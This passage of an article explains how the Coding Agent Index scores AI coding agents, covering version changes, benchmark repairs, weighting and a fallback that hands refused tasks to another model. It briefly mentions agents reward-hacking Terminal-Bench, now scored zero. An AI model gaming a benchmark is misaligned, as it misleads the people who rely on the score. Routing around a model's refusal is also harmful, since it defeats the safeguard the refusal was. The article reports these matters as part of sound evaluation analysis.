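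When a model refuses a task, some agents switch to another model, often a weaker one, to finish it. Artificial Analysis scores the result like any other. The row for Claude Code with Fable 5.2 has this fallback switched on, so its 58 points may include work by another model. This is reasonable for comparing products, since customers with the same settings would also get the substitute, but misleading if the 58 is read as Fable 5.2's own score.

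Safety filters can also change after the test. In version 1.4, Artificial Analysis added a note that it had seen more safety filtering on one company's service since measuring it. As a result, customers might have got worse results than the index showed, even though the model had the same name.

### Eight versions in seven months

| Version | Month (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
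| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE replaces SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA |
| 1.2 | July | Answers to questions must meet every criterion |
| 1.3 | July | Refined scoring of questions |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1; reward hacking on it scores zero |
| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, with harder tasks; DeepSWE 1.1 |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 replaces DeepSWE |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1 |

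Many of these changes had good reasons. OpenAI estimated in July that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and by then the index had dropped its version of that benchmark. The best agents were also solving well over 80% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which left little room to tell them apart.

But scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 77.2 in June, according to Amplifying, whereas Claude Code with the newer Fable 5.2 now scores 58. The score is lower because the tasks became harder and the scoring stricter, not because the agent got worse.

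Even repairing a benchmark can change the results. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1. Agents had failed some of them because of outdated software, unsuitable machines or faulty instructions. According to Snorkel AI, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher on the revised benchmark than on the old version. Because the index is an average of three parts, that would raise it by about four points without any improvement in the agent.

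The index adopted this revision and the new penalty for reward hacking in version 1.4. In Artificial Analysis's comparison, Claude Code with Opus 5 rose from 67 to 68, while Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 67 to 65. Someone who compared the index's July and August scores might have concluded that Claude Code had pulled ahead.

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have indicated how much of the old results can be reused. When the first digit changes, the tasks or conditions have changed and agents must run the tasks again. When only the second digit changes, regrading the saved results is enough, as Artificial Analysis did for version 4.1. Replacing DeepSWE with FrontierCode is more drastic, because old agents have no saved results on the new tasks. To measure progress from June to November, someone would have to run June's agents on November's benchmarks. Artificial Analysis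 (2026) has introduced a separate Progress Index that tracks models on one continuous scale, but it doesn't make old Coding Agent Index scores comparable with new ones.

### One score or three

A composite score is useful for a team that does many kinds of work and wants one subscription for everybody. It has a smaller sampling error than any of its parts, and a flaw in one benchmark affects only a third of the score. A company that trains its model for one of the benchmarks also gains less than it would on that benchmark's own leaderboard.

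The weights are a choice, however, and Artificial Analysis uses different ones in its broader Intelligence Index, where FrontierCode counts for 15%, Terminal-Bench for 10% and repository questions for nothing. If we apply the same 60:40 split between FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench to the three products' current scores, Claude Code gets 55, Codex 51 and OpenCode 29. Codex's lead over OpenCode grows from 13 points to 22.

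Equal weights suit a developer only if her work is divided that way. The score for questions, where the three products are within seven points of each other, is more relevant to someone who spends most of the day working out what an inherited old system does. Artificial Analysis advises reading the index alongside the separate scores.

For many kinds of task, the separate scores don't help much either. They distinguish between changing code, working on the command line and answering questions, but none is for documentation, user interfaces or small bug fixes. A developer who only fixes small bugs can use FrontierCode to draw up a shortlist, but its tasks are much larger than hers. She would learn more by giving two agents the same 30 bugs from her own project. That is far too few to detect a difference of five points, but enough to choose between the agents if one fixes 24 bugs and the other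 12.
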